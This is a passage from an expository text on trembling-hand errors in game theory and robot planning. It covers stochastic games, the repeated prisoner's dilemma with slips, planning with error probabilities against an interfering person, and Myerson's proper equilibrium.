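of its time working, so this is also its average reward. If q is 0.1, the average is about 0.91 for ε = 0.01 and 0.99 for ε = 0.001, and it approaches 1 as errors become rarer. The difference in relative value between working and being broken is 1/(q + ε), or about 9.9 when ε is 0.001. This makes sense, because a repair takes ten stages on average and the robot loses 1 per stage while it waits.

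Thuijsman and colleagues prove that perfect equilibria exist under average rewards if the game is *irreducible*, meaning that play can eventually get from any state to any other, whichever stationary strategies the players use. The players then visit every state repeatedly, their average rewards don't depend on the starting state, and these rewards vary continuously with their strategies. The rest of the proof and the three equivalent descriptions are the same as for discounted games.

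Irreducibility rules out any absorbing state in a game with more than one state. The robot with repairs isn't irreducible, because a robot that never errs never visits the repair shop. Thuijsman and colleagues mention a weaker condition that is enough for continuity alone, and the robot meets it. Under any pair of stationary strategies, there must be exactly one *ergodic set*, a group of states that play can't leave and within which it keeps returning to every state. The robot always has one such set, which contains only the working state when there are no errors and both states when there are.

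### When nobody repairs the robot

Now set q to zero, so that a single error destroys the robot. It earns 1 at every stage up to and including the one at which it errs, and 0 after that. The probability that it is still working at stage n is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, so its discounted reward is

$$(1-\beta)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\beta^{\,n-1}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}=\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0 |
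|---|---|---|---|---|
| **β = 0.9** | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| **β = 0.99** | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |
| **β = 0.999** | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |
| **β = 0.9999** | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1 |
| **Average reward** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value rises towards 1 along any row, where β is fixed, as errors become rarer, and falls towards 0 down any column with a positive ε as the player becomes more patient. So the limit is 1 if ε goes to 0 first and β then goes to 1, but 0 if β goes to 1 first. If they change together with ε = c(1 − β) for a fixed c, the limit is 1/(1 + c), which can be anything between 0 and 1.

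The robot's value depends on how long it is likely to survive compared with how far ahead its owner looks. The robot lasts 1/ε stages on average, and a discount factor of β corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − β) stages. When these are equal, as they are along the diagonal of 0.50s, the robot is worth about half as much as one that never errs. An unlimited horizon is longer than any finite lifetime, so the average is 0 for every positive ε.

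This can rule out a perfect equilibrium even in a one-player game. Suppose the robot can move permanently, at any stage, to a safe job with a reward of 1/2 per stage. If it never errs, it should stay in the dangerous job and earn 1 per stage forever. In the perturbed game, it will eventually either move to the safe job or fall, so its average reward is half the probability that it moves before it falls. Its best strategy is therefore to move as soon as it can. This is true however small the minimum probabilities are, so the limit of these strategies is to move at once. But in the original game, moving at once earns an average of 1/2 and staying earns 1, so the limit isn't an equilibrium, and the game has no perfect equilibrium under average rewards.

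With any discount factor below 1, the problem disappears. Staying is better than moving as long as the discounted reward from the dangerous job is above 1/2, which is the case if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}.$$

At β = 0.99, this requires an error rate ε below about 0.0101. For every β below 1, ε eventually falls below the threshold as the trembles vanish, so staying is a perfect equilibrium. But the threshold shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, and under average rewards no positive error rate is small enough.

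### The four-state game

Thuijsman and colleagues make the point with a two-player game with four states. The players have a choice only in state 1, where player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks one of three columns. The game in the table follows the same pattern, with payoffs chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. In cells marked "stay", the players get the payoffs shown and choose again. In cells marked "for ever", play moves to an absorbing state where the players get the payoffs shown at every stage.

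| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 2, stay | 0, 1 for ever | 0, 0 for ever |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 for ever | 1, 1 for ever | 0, 2, stay |

Row 1 and column 1 form an equilibrium under average rewards. Player 1 earns 1 per stage and would get 0 by switching to row 2. Player 2 earns 2 per stage and would get only 1 or 0 from another column.

Once the players tremble, they can't stay in state 1 forever. Player 2's average payoff depends only on where play ends up, and only column 2 leads to an absorbing state with a positive payoff for player 2. So player 2 gives column 2 as much probability as the minimum probabilities allow, whatever player 1 does and however small the minimums are. In any perfect equilibrium, player 2 would therefore have to choose column 2 with certainty.

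Player 1's best reply to column 2 is row 2. But if player 1 is certain to choose row 2, player 2 should switch to column 3 and collect 2 at every stage. This rules out the only remaining candidate, so the game has no perfect equilibrium. The same reasoning, from column 2 to row 2 to column 3, applies to the original example by Thuijsman and colleagues.

Player 2's best reply jumps when the probability of row 1 reaches zero. Column 3 is the best choice if that probability is exactly zero, but a terrible one if it is one in a billion, because column 3 will eventually coincide with row 1 and leave player 2 with nothing forever. A continuous reward function would not allow this jump.

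Row 1 and column 1 are nevertheless a perfect equilibrium for every discount factor below 1, as Thuijsman and colleagues report of the corresponding pair in their game. In the game above, suppose player 1 intends row 1 but slips to row 2 with probability ε. At β = 0.99, ignoring player 2's own trembles, column 1 remains better than column 2 for player 2 as long as ε is below about 0.0099. The limit is therefore row 1 and column 1 if the trembles vanish before the players become patient, but row 2 and column 2 if the players become patient first, while the trembles stay fixed.

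The order mattered because Thuijsman and colleagues hoped that perfect equilibria would help them study whether near-equilibria exist under average rewards. *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games* (Thuijsman, 1992) describes this as the major open problem in the field. One approach was to follow stationary equilibria of the discounted game as β approached 1, and perfect equilibria might give better sequences to follow. Nicolas Vieille later proved that near-equilibria exist in every two-player stochastic game, but they can require strategies that depend on the history of play.

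In planning real operations, the choice between a discounted and an average reward partly determines how rare disasters are treated. If the warehouse robot makes trips forever and nobody replaces it, its average reward is 0 on both the short route and the long one, since two errors in a row are bound to happen eventually. The average therefore doesn't distinguish between the routes, even though the robot may last a hundred times longer on one than on the other. Discounting, a fixed number of trips, or a cost for replacing the robot would each reflect that difference.

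### Two tit-for-tat players

A mistake can change a long-run average without doing permanent damage. In the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) at every stage. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. A player who follows *tit-for-tat* cooperates at the first stage and then copies the other player's previous move. If the state is the last pair of moves, the repeated game is a stochastic game with four main states, CC, CD, DC and DD, and tit-for-tat is a stationary strategy.

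Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes cooperate forever and average 3. From CD, however, they would alternate between CD and DC and average 2.5, and from DD they would keep defecting and average 1. Tit-for-tat without errors therefore has three ergodic sets. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes the general case of two players following deterministic strategies of this sort. Without errors they end up in a loop, and with a small error rate they escape it after a time on the order of one divided by the error rate.

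Suppose each player carries out the wrong move with probability ε, independently of the other. From CD, player 1 intends D and player 2 intends C, so the intended next state is DC. Play reaches DC if neither player slips, CC or DD if one slips, and CD if both do. The pattern is similar everywhere. Any given state is the intended next state from exactly one of the four states. It takes one slip to reach it from two others, and two slips from the last. If all four states are equally likely now, the probability of any particular state at the next stage is therefore

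$$\tfrac14\left[(1-\varepsilon)^2+2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^2\right]=\tfrac14 .$$

So the four states remain equally likely. If ε is strictly between 0 and 1, play can move from any state to any other in a single stage, which guarantees that the probabilities settle down to these values from any starting point. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017) uses the same kind of calculation for a wider class of strategies, and notes that the initial state doesn't matter in the long run once there are errors. Each player's average is

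$$\frac{3+0+5+1}{4}=2.25 .$$

Slips lower the average payoff from 3 to 2.25 regardless of their rate, whether they occur once in ten stages or once in a million.

A lower error rate does delay the damage. The probability that a given player cooperates at stage n is 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ/2. For ε = 0.001, it falls to 0.75 after about 350 stages. A player with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore loses much less than the average implies, with an expected payoff of 2.90 for ε = 0.001 and 2.53 for ε = 0.01.

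Patient players would not want to follow tit-for-tat after a slip. Suppose player 1 defects by accident. If player 2 retaliates, player 2 earns 5, then 0, then 5 again, and so on, for a discounted reward of 5/(1 + β). If player 2 cooperates instead, both players keep cooperating and player 2 earns 3 at every stage. Cooperating is better whenever β is above 2/3. For those values of β, tit-for-tat is not optimal from every state, so it isn't a perfect equilibrium of this game.

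Some other strategies do recover. A player who uses *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats the last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect at the next stage and then return to cooperation. Each slip lowers a player's total payoff by 2.5 on average, and there are about 2ε slips per stage, so for small ε the average payoff per stage is about 3 − 5ε. This approaches 3 as errors vanish because, without errors, these players return to CC from every state, which leaves only one ergodic set.

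With these payoffs, a player who deliberately defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 immediately and loses 2 at the next stage, so defecting benefits anyone who discounts the future at all. A player can also use *generous tit-for-tat*, cooperating after some fraction of the other player's defections so that retaliation ends by chance.

*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat* proposes a remedy that doesn't rely on chance. A player who notices their own error temporarily does the opposite of what the other player did last. If Alice defects by accident against Bob, who plays tit-for-tat, she defects again while he retaliates, then cooperates while he copies her second defection. Both cooperate at the next stage. The remedy requires Alice to know that she made an error, which is plausible if her hand trembled but not if she misunderstood the situation.

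*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) compares 26 deterministic strategies in a game where players take turns instead of moving simultaneously and sometimes make errors. The successful strategy, Forgiver, answers a defection with one defection and then tries to cooperate again, even if the other player has kept defecting.

### Voters, networks and crowds

Economists have used trembles to rule out implausible equilibria in voting. Suppose three people vote by majority between two proposals, and all three prefer the first. If all of them vote for the second, no single voter can change the result, so this is an equilibrium. If the other two voters each tremble with probability ε, a voter can decide the outcome with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and voting for the first becomes the only best choice. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin developed *Markov trembling-hand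 perfect equilibrium* for dynamic versions of this problem, in which today's decision can change who votes tomorrow or what they vote on. "Markov" means that the players' choices depend only on the current state.

Solving one game with a small ε is not enough to find such an equilibrium. Li and colleagues start from an artificial game with a known solution and gradually turn it into the game they want to solve, following the path of solutions as the game changes. An extra term in the players' payoffs keeps every action's probability above its current minimum for most of the path. The term then disappears, the minimums shrink to zero, and the path ends at a perfect stationary equilibrium. They test the method on models of competing firms and legislative bargaining. Cao, Li and Dang (2025), in *Variants of Harsanyi's tracing procedures for selecting a perfect stationary equilibrium*, use a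 different path, along which each player initially responds to a fixed guess about what the others will do and gradually gives more weight to what they actually do.

Trembles can get selfish devices in a computer network out of a deadlock. In *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents*, Collet, Fraigniaud and Penna (2016) consider devices that must agree on which of them will relay messages, which uses energy. No two neighbours may both relay, and every device that doesn't relay must have a neighbour that does. The devices make random proposals in rounds until no conflicts are left, and each does better if agreement comes early and the work goes to another device. Some Nash equilibria take arbitrarily many rounds, because the devices keep blocking one another with the same choices. Collet and colleagues prove that these games, which have no fixed last round, have trembling-hand perfect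 equilibria, in which such blocking doesn't occur. Their existence result requires continuous payoffs, and a device's payoff shrinks by a constant factor with each round, so the distant future matters little. In *Dynamic Games with Noisy Informational Asymmetries*, Fabbri and Moroni (2024) prove existence for another class of infinite games, in which each player's private information includes some individual noise.

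The most recent work concerns *mean field games*, which model very large populations. Each player is too small to affect the population alone and responds only to how the population is distributed. Such games often have several equilibria.

Campi, Di Persio and Zorzi (2026) give an example in *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Mean Field Games*. Players start at position 0 on a line, and each chooses a speed between 0 and 1 for a fixed period while random noise also moves them. At the end, each player's reward is their own position multiplied by the average position of the crowd. If everybody chooses speed 0, the average is 0, so nobody's expected reward depends on their own speed, and standing still is an equilibrium. If everybody chooses speed 1, the average is positive, so speed 1 is the best reply, and this is the only other equilibrium. When players tremble, some move forward by mistake,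 which makes the average positive and speed 1 the only best reply, so standing still is not trembling-hand perfect.

The result depends on which mistakes are possible. If players can also move backwards, at speeds down to −1, errors in the two directions can cancel out, so the average stays at 0 and standing still passes the test. Campi and colleagues point this out, and it is a useful warning, because the added speeds restore the equilibrium only by making new errors possible.

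Their definition also differs from Selten's because, with a continuum of actions, the best reply may shift slightly with every change in the trembles and never exactly equal the equilibrium strategy. So they use one sequence for the trembling crowd and another for the best replies to it, and require both to converge to the equilibrium. The crowd's trembles must also affect its movement as the model specifies. Otherwise a theorist could add trembles to people's choices while leaving the crowd where it was, and every equilibrium would count as perfect. They prove that such a perfect equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions over a fixed, finite period.

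*A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium for a Certain Class of Mean Field Games* (Graber, 2025) takes inspiration from Selten but adds noise to the players' movement instead of their choices, then lets the noise vanish. In the warehouse robot example, this noise is a slippery floor, not an execution error. Graber stresses that a rule for selecting equilibria is a modelling choice and that more than one rule can be reasonable.

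Graber also shows that a game with finitely many players can have several equilibria even when the corresponding mean field game has only one. A game with a million players may therefore behave differently from one with infinitely many. Adding trembles raises the question of whether to let the number of players go to infinity first or the trembles go to zero first. Campi and colleagues leave open what happens when both limits are taken together.

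## Planning with known error probabilities

A working robot keeps making mistakes at some definite rate, and its owner needs the best strategy for that rate. In their planning method, Yu and colleagues treat trembling-hand errors as real mistakes of this kind and assume that the planner knows the probability of each one.

### From intended actions to outcomes

Yu and colleagues write the error distribution as a function err, where err(s, a)(a′) is the probability that the robot carries out action a′ when it intends a in state s. In their example, a robot arm that intends to put a blue block at location 2 does so with probability 0.9, puts the blue block at location 3 with probability 0.04, and puts a red block at location 2 with probability 0.06.

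These probabilities can differ between states, so a modeller can make the arm clumsier when it has to reach across the table. But they depend only on the current state and the intended action, so an arm that has just made a mistake is no more likely to make another unless the state records the first one.

Suppose that the arm works alone and that each action has one definite result. Write f(s, a′) for the state that follows when the robot carries out action a′ in state s. If the robot intends a, the probability that it ends up in state t is

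$$p(t\mid s,a)=\sum_{a'\,:\,f(s,a')=t}\mathrm{err}(s,a)(a').$$

The sum covers every action that leads to t. These are the transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, so the planner can use standard methods from here on. Let V(s) be the highest probability of achieving the goal from state s. It is 1 if the robot has already achieved the goal, and otherwise

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{a'}\mathrm{err}(s,a)(a')\,V(f(s,a')).$$

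This is a *Bellman equation*, which gives the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Suppose the arm's chance of finishing the arch is 0.95 with the blue block at location 2, 0.90 with the blue block at location 3, and 0.50 with the red block at location 2. Intending to put the blue block at location 2 is then worth

$$0.9\times0.95+0.04\times0.90+0.06\times0.50=0.921.$$

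The planner does this for every available action and picks the best. The values on the right-hand side are unknown at first, so the planner starts with 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applies the equation to every state until the values converge. This procedure is called *value iteration*.

The values on the right already allow for every later mistake, and the robot has a planned response to each of them.

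### Goals with several parts

Many jobs involve more than reaching a particular place. Yu and colleagues write goals in *linear temporal logic on finite traces* (LTLf), a formal language that describes finite sequences of events using operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". A warehouse robot's goal might be to eventually deliver a parcel, stay out of the packing station until it has collected the parcel, and never enter the loading bay.

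A program can translate any LTLf formula into a *finite automaton*, a machine that tracks how much of the job is done. Here it records only whether the robot has yet to collect the parcel, is carrying it, has delivered it, or has broken a rule. The planner combines this record with the robot's position, so being at a junction with the parcel is a different state from being there without it. In the enlarged MDP, the robot has to reach a state in which the job is done, and the Bellman equation still applies.

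This can take a lot of computation when the formula is long. When the environment is an adversary, finding a strategy for an LTLf goal is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula, so the time can grow doubly exponentially with that length in the worst case.

### A person who interferes

Suppose someone at the same table can move blocks after each of the robot's actions. Yu and colleagues look for the strategy with the best chance of success if this person is as obstructive as possible. They don't assign probabilities to the person's moves.

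Each action the robot carries out leads to a set of possible states, with one state for each thing the person might do next. If the robot intends to put the blue block at location 2, there are three such sets, with probabilities 0.9, 0.04 and 0.06. One set is selected at random according to these probabilities, and the person then chooses a state from it.

A model of this kind is called an *MDP with set-valued transitions*. *Planning under Risk and Knightian Uncertainty* (Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros, 2007) introduced it by combining planning in which every outcome has a known probability with planning under Knightian uncertainty, where the planner knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

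Let p(Θ) be the probability of the set Θ, which is the probability in err(s, a) of the action that leads to it. (If two actions lead to the same set, their probabilities add up.) The person's plan picks one state t(Θ) from each set. The robot wants the action whose worst case is best, so

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{t}\;\sum_{\Theta}p(\Theta)\,V(t(\Theta)),$$

where the minimum is over every combination of picks. But the person moves after seeing what the robot did, so a pick from one set doesn't restrict the pick from another. The person can make each term of the sum as small as possible separately, and the minimum can move inside the sum:

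$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{\Theta}p(\Theta)\,\min_{t\in\Theta}V(t).$$

Picking at random from a set wouldn't help the person, because an average can't be lower than the smallest value averaged. In the example, suppose the most damaging response lowers the three values from 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.45. The action is then worth 0.824 instead of 0.921.

Trevizan and colleagues derived this simplified equation. With three sets of ten states each, it requires looking up 30 values instead of going through all 1,000 ways to pick one state from each set.

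More general models don't allow this shortcut. If a planner knows only that the probability of each outcome lies in some range, it can't treat the outcomes separately, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and raising one means lowering another. Each time it updates the values, it has to solve a small minimisation problem for every state and action. With set-valued transitions, it only has to find the smallest number in each set. Yu and colleagues show that the time needed to reach a precision δ is at most proportional to

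$$|S|^2\,|A|\,F\log(1/\delta),$$

where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and F is the largest number of sets that any intended action can lead to.

### Building an arch

The block-building problem predates this method. Early versions treated the person as an adversary, which tends to make the robot build its arch as far from the person as it can. In *Finite-Horizon Synthesis for Probabilistic Manipulation Domains*, Wells, Kingston and colleagues (2021) objected that this is inefficient if the person is trying to help. They modelled both the person and the robot with probabilities. In one of their examples, the robot picks up a block successfully with probability 0.9 and the person leaves the blocks alone with probability 0.4, so the chance of an uninterrupted, successful pick-up is 0.36. They tested their planner on a real robot arm, but acknowledged that modelling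 people with probabilities is difficult and assumed a suitable model was available.

Yu and colleagues keep the error probabilities for the robot's hand but again treat the person as an adversary. This makes the robot more cautious but removes the need to forecast human behaviour. They have to limit the person to K moves, because someone who could interfere forever could remove every block the robot placed.

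In one run in the paper, a strategy deals with both problems. The robot puts a green block in the right place, but its hand trembles as it places the blue block, which ends up at location 3 instead of 2. The person then puts the red block, which belongs elsewhere in the arch, at location 2. The robot takes the red block away and eventually finishes the arch.

The experiments used two to six blocks. For five blocks, Yu and colleagues also varied the number of moves the person could make:

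| Human moves allowed (K) | States | Time to build the model (seconds) | Time to find a strategy (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,724 | 3 | 46 |
| 4 | 2,155 | 5 | 79 |
| 5 | 2,586 | 7 | 132 |
| 6 | 3,017 | 9 | 190 |
| 7 | 3,448 | 12 | 264 |
| 8 | 3,879 | 16 | 347 |

The number of states grows linearly with K because each state includes a count, from 0 to K, of the moves the person has used, and there are 431 arrangements of the blocks for each count. Between K = 3 and K = 8, the number of states slightly more than doubles, while the time to find a strategy increases more than sevenfold. Some faster growth in time is expected because the bound on the running time contains the square of the number of states.

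These models are small only because the program leaves out impossible arrangements. A simple encoding with a yes-or-no entry for each combination of block and place would allow about a billion arrangements of five blocks. Nearly all of them put one block in two places at once or break some other physical rule.

Yu and colleagues took the error probabilities as inputs and didn't compare them with the mistakes of a real robot arm. Their experiments measured the size of the models and the time needed to solve them. The results are good evidence that a planner can allow for trembles and interference in a problem with a few thousand states, but not that a strategy computed from the probabilities 0.9, 0.04 and 0.06 would work well on any particular robot.

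### Patrols, batteries and rules written by language models

Later papers have extended the method to harder jobs, still with assumed error probabilities. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, consider jobs that never end. Their robot patrols a map of hexagonal cells, repeatedly visiting three groups of base stations without entering an obstacle. It moves forward successfully with probability 0.8, moves backward with probability 0.7, and turns right or left with probability 0.9. The sets of possible states have a different source here. The robot doesn't know exactly where it is within a cell, so a correct move forward can take it into either of two neighbouring cells.

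If a robot on an endless patrol risks a fatal error on every round, it will eventually make one. The planner therefore looks for a *winning region*, the set of states from which some strategy completes the patrol with probability 1. However often a robot following such a strategy slips, none of the possible slips leads to an obstacle. Its overall chance of success is its chance of reaching the region. On a map with 50 cells, the region contained 509 of the model's 800 states, and the best guaranteed chance of success was 0.85.

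The winning region depends only on which errors are possible, not on how likely they are. If the true success rate for moving forward were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the robot would be less likely to reach the region but just as safe inside it. If the modeller had left out a possible error, however, the robot could fail even inside the region.

In 1,000 simulated patrols of 2,000 steps each, the robot succeeded 868 times. This is consistent with the guarantee of 0.85, especially since the simulated environment acted randomly rather than adversarially. But the simulation used the planner's own error probabilities, so it tested the calculation without testing whether those probabilities were accurate.

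*Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds battery limits to the planning problem. Vehicles carry goods around a network of warehouses, some with charging stations. In the basic model, a move takes a vehicle to the intended warehouse with probability 0.8 and to a different one with probability 0.2. A person may also send it somewhere else. The planner maximises the chance of completing the delivery while ensuring that the vehicle never runs out of charge, whatever the person does and whichever errors occur.

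The battery level has to be part of the state, which makes the model much larger. Yin and colleagues reduce it by first removing states and actions that would require more charge than the vehicle has, whatever route it takes. With 16 warehouses, this cuts the number of states from 15,906 to 6,618 and the computing time from 247 to 193 seconds, while the chance of success stays at 0.811.

If the assumed error rate were wrong and moves really succeeded with probability 0.6, the figure of 0.811 would no longer hold. The battery guarantee still would, because it covers every sequence of moves that has any chance of happening.

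In the newest work, *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the robot's strategy as a short list of rules that the robot can use on many different grid maps. A typical rule allows moves that bring the robot closer to its next goal and can't cause it to slip into the path of a moving obstacle. Before the robot uses the rules on a new map, a *probabilistic model checker*, which computes the probabilities of events in a stochastic model, tests whether the rules meet the requirements there. Rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on about 90% of the new maps.

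Every move in these grids succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. A slip has the same effect as choosing to move sideways. The checker computes the resulting probabilities to within about a billionth, but it cannot check whether 0.7 is right. In one example, a list of rules fails on a map because the robot reaches its second goal before its third with probability 0.793 and the requirement is 0.8, so the same rules might have passed with a slightly more reliable robot.

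*LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input* (Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi, 2024), which shares two authors with the block-building study, deals with errors without using probabilities. The errors are in what the agent senses, not in how it carries out its actions. The agent's strategy must achieve its main goal if the sensor readings are correct, and at least a more modest backup goal if they aren't. In one example, a hiker wants to eat all the edible berries along a trail but may not recognise the poisonous ones. If a medicinal herb grows on the trail, she can eat every berry, pick the herb on the way and take it at the end.

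### How accurate the error rate has to be

A planner's error probabilities are only assumptions, and whether that matters depends on the decision. It hardly matters for the choice between the two warehouse routes, provided that errors are independent.

The robot needs only one error rate ε here, because all wrong moves at an exposed step have the same effect. The short route has one exposed step, so the robot arrives with probability 1 − ε.

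For the long route, let V₁ be the probability of arriving from just before the first exposed step, V₂ from just before the second, and so on. The robot makes the correct move at step k with probability 1 − ε. If it slips, it still recovers with probability 1 − ε. In both cases it continues from just past the step, so the Bellman equation gives

$$V_k=(1-\varepsilon)V_{k+1}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)V_{k+1}=(1-\varepsilon^2)V_{k+1}.$$

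There are four exposed steps and no danger after the last one, so V₅ = 1 and the robot arrives with probability (1 − ε²)⁴.

| Error rate (ε) | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999996 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

At an error rate of 0.01, the owner can expect to lose 100 robots in 10,000 trips on the short route and about 4 on the long one. The short route becomes better only when ε is above about 0.28, where

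$$(1-\varepsilon)^3(1+\varepsilon)^4=1.$$

A robot that gets more than a quarter of its moves wrong is unlikely to be in use. The owner can therefore choose the long route without knowing whether the robot errs once in ten moves or once in a thousand.

Predicting the losses requires a better estimate of the error rate ε. The expected loss on the long route is about 4ε² robots per trip, so doubling the error rate from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the expected loss from 4 to 16 robots per 10,000 trips.

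The owner would also need a better estimate of ε to choose a route if the long route's extra time mattered. Suppose it reduced the value of a delivery by half a percent. The long route would then be worth taking only if ε were above about 0.005. An owner who couldn't tell whether the robot errs once in a hundred moves or once in a thousand wouldn't know which route to choose.

Even when the long route carries no penalty, the case for it depends on the term ε², the probability of a slip followed by a failed recovery. That probability would be much higher if a jammed wheel could cause both.

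## How the assumed pattern of errors changes the prediction

A single error rate is enough to compare the two warehouse routes. When different mistakes have different consequences, their relative probabilities also matter, and can determine the best choice no matter how small they all are.

### Myerson's three-by-three game

The standard example comes from *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978), and *Computational Game Theory* (Dán, 2025) still includes it as an exercise. Both players receive the payoff shown in each cell.

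| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **Bottom** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Without the last row and column, this is the first two-by-two game from the discussion of perfect equilibrium, where (Top, Left) was the only perfect equilibrium. Adding them makes (Middle, Centre) a perfect equilibrium, even though they add only losses and Bottom never does better than Middle.

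Suppose player 2 intends Centre but plays Left with probability x and Right with probability y. Top then earns player 1 x − 9y, and Middle earns −7y. Top is better exactly when

$$x>2y.$$

If the error probabilities x and y are both one in a thousand, Top earns player 1 −0.008 and Middle earns −0.007, so player 1 should stay with Middle. If x stays the same and y falls to one in ten thousand, Top earns 0.0001 and Middle earns −0.0007, so player 1 should switch to Top. Dividing both probabilities by a million would not change either choice.

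The same calculation applies to player 2. With equal trembles, Middle and Centre therefore remain best replies to each other as the trembles shrink to zero. Perfection requires only one such pattern of trembles, so (Middle, Centre) is perfect. (Top, Left) is stable under any pattern of vanishing trembles, because a player who deviated from it would lose at least 1. The other pure-strategy equilibrium, (Bottom, Right), isn't perfect because its strategies are weakly dominated.

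### Making costly mistakes rarer

Near (Middle, Centre), playing Left by mistake hardly lowers player 2's payoff, while playing Right lowers it by about 7. Myerson argued, in van Damme's summary, that players try harder to prevent mistakes that lose them more, so these mistakes happen much less often.

Myerson's definition uses a list of strategies, one for each player, that give every action a positive probability. The list is *ε-proper* if, whenever one of a player's actions earns less than another, the probability of the worse action is at most ε times that of the better one. A *proper equilibrium* is a limit of ε-proper lists as ε goes to zero. Every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is also perfect.

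In Myerson's game, Right is a worse choice than Left near (Middle, Centre), so the probability of Right, y, can be at most ε times the probability of Left, x. If ε is below 1/2, x is more than 2y, which makes Top a better choice than Middle. The definition of proper equilibrium then requires Middle to be much less likely than Top, so play can't stay near (Middle, Centre), and (Top, Left) is the only proper equilibrium.

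Properness also solves the earlier problem with mistakes over whole plans. In the game where player 1 chooses Out or In, (Out, Right) survived because player 2 could expect "In, then Down" to be a more common mistake than "In, then Up". Down always earns player 1 less than Up, so properness makes it the rarer mistake. Player 2 then plays Left, and player 1 goes In. Van Damme reports a general version of this result. If a table of the players' complete plans has a proper equilibrium, every game tree that produces that table has a sequential equilibrium with the same outcome.

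One objection to properness is that the likelihood of some mistakes doesn't depend on their consequences. A loose wire in a robot's controller is as likely to fail beside the loading bay as in the middle of an empty floor. Properness also requires more harmful mistakes to become infinitely rarer than less harmful ones, which doesn't follow from people being more careful when more is at stake.

Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, model that care explicitly. A player chooses a mistake probability ε and pays an effort cost that grows without limit as ε approaches zero. One of their cost functions is δ(ε − ln ε), where δ measures how much effort matters compared with the game's payoffs. If a mistake loses L on average, the player minimises the total of εL and this cost by choosing

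$$\varepsilon=\frac{\delta}{\delta+L}.$$

When δ is small, a mistake that reduces the player's payoff by seven times as much is about one-seventh as likely, not infinitely rarer. The player in this model controls how often lapses occur but not which action a lapse produces. If a lapse is equally likely to produce each action, (Middle, Centre) survives in Myerson's game.

Rational carelessness can also change which warehouse route is safer. Suppose a human operator steers the robot and makes a mistake with probability f where it would be fatal, either beside the loading bay or during a recovery. At each of the four exposed steps on the long route, the operator slips with probability h. The robot is lost with probability f on the short route and about 4hf on the long one, so the long route is safer only if h is below about 1/4. An operator who concentrates only when a mistake would be fatal,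 and slips at half of the other exposed steps, would lose about twice as many robots on the long route as on the short one. Van Damme and Weibull's model can produce slips this frequent. In one of their examples, a player's mistake does harm only if the other player errs too, and the player still errs half the time even as the effort needed to avoid mistakes becomes negligible.

### Requiring an equilibrium to survive every pattern

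A more cautious approach requires an equilibrium to survive every pattern of small mistakes. Game theorists call such an equilibrium *strictly perfect*, but some games have none.

Suppose player 1 can choose Top, Middle or Bottom, and Top is always best. Player 2 chooses Left or Right, which affects player 2's payoff only if player 1 slips. Left earns player 2 a payoff of 1 if player 1 slips to Middle, and Right earns 1 if player 1 slips to Bottom. Player 2 should play Left if slips to Middle are more likely and Right if slips to Bottom are more likely, so no single strategy, even a random one, is best in both cases.

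One solution is to accept a set of strategies as the answer. Here the set would contain Top for player 1 and every mixture of Left and Right for player 2. Van Damme describes a concept of this kind, *persistent equilibrium*, which Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet proposed in 1984. They look for minimal sets that contain a best reply to anything the players might do nearby. The concept can rule out sensible agreements. For example, if two people want to meet but prefer different places, the equilibrium in which both randomise isn't persistent. Van Damme thinks the concept suits learning and evolution better than players who reason their way to an equilibrium.

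### Populations that learn and sometimes err

Models of learning describe how a population's play changes and which equilibrium it spends the most time in. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed that rare mistakes can single out one equilibrium. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) explains the idea with the following game (the action names are added here).

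| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| **Safe** | 4, 0 | 6, 6 |

Suppose 100 people each choose Safe or Risky every period and play that action against everyone else. Each person picks the best reply to what the others did in the previous period. The best reply is Safe if at least 40 of the other 99 people chose Safe, and Risky otherwise. The population soon settles on all Risky or all Safe and, if no one makes mistakes, stays there forever.

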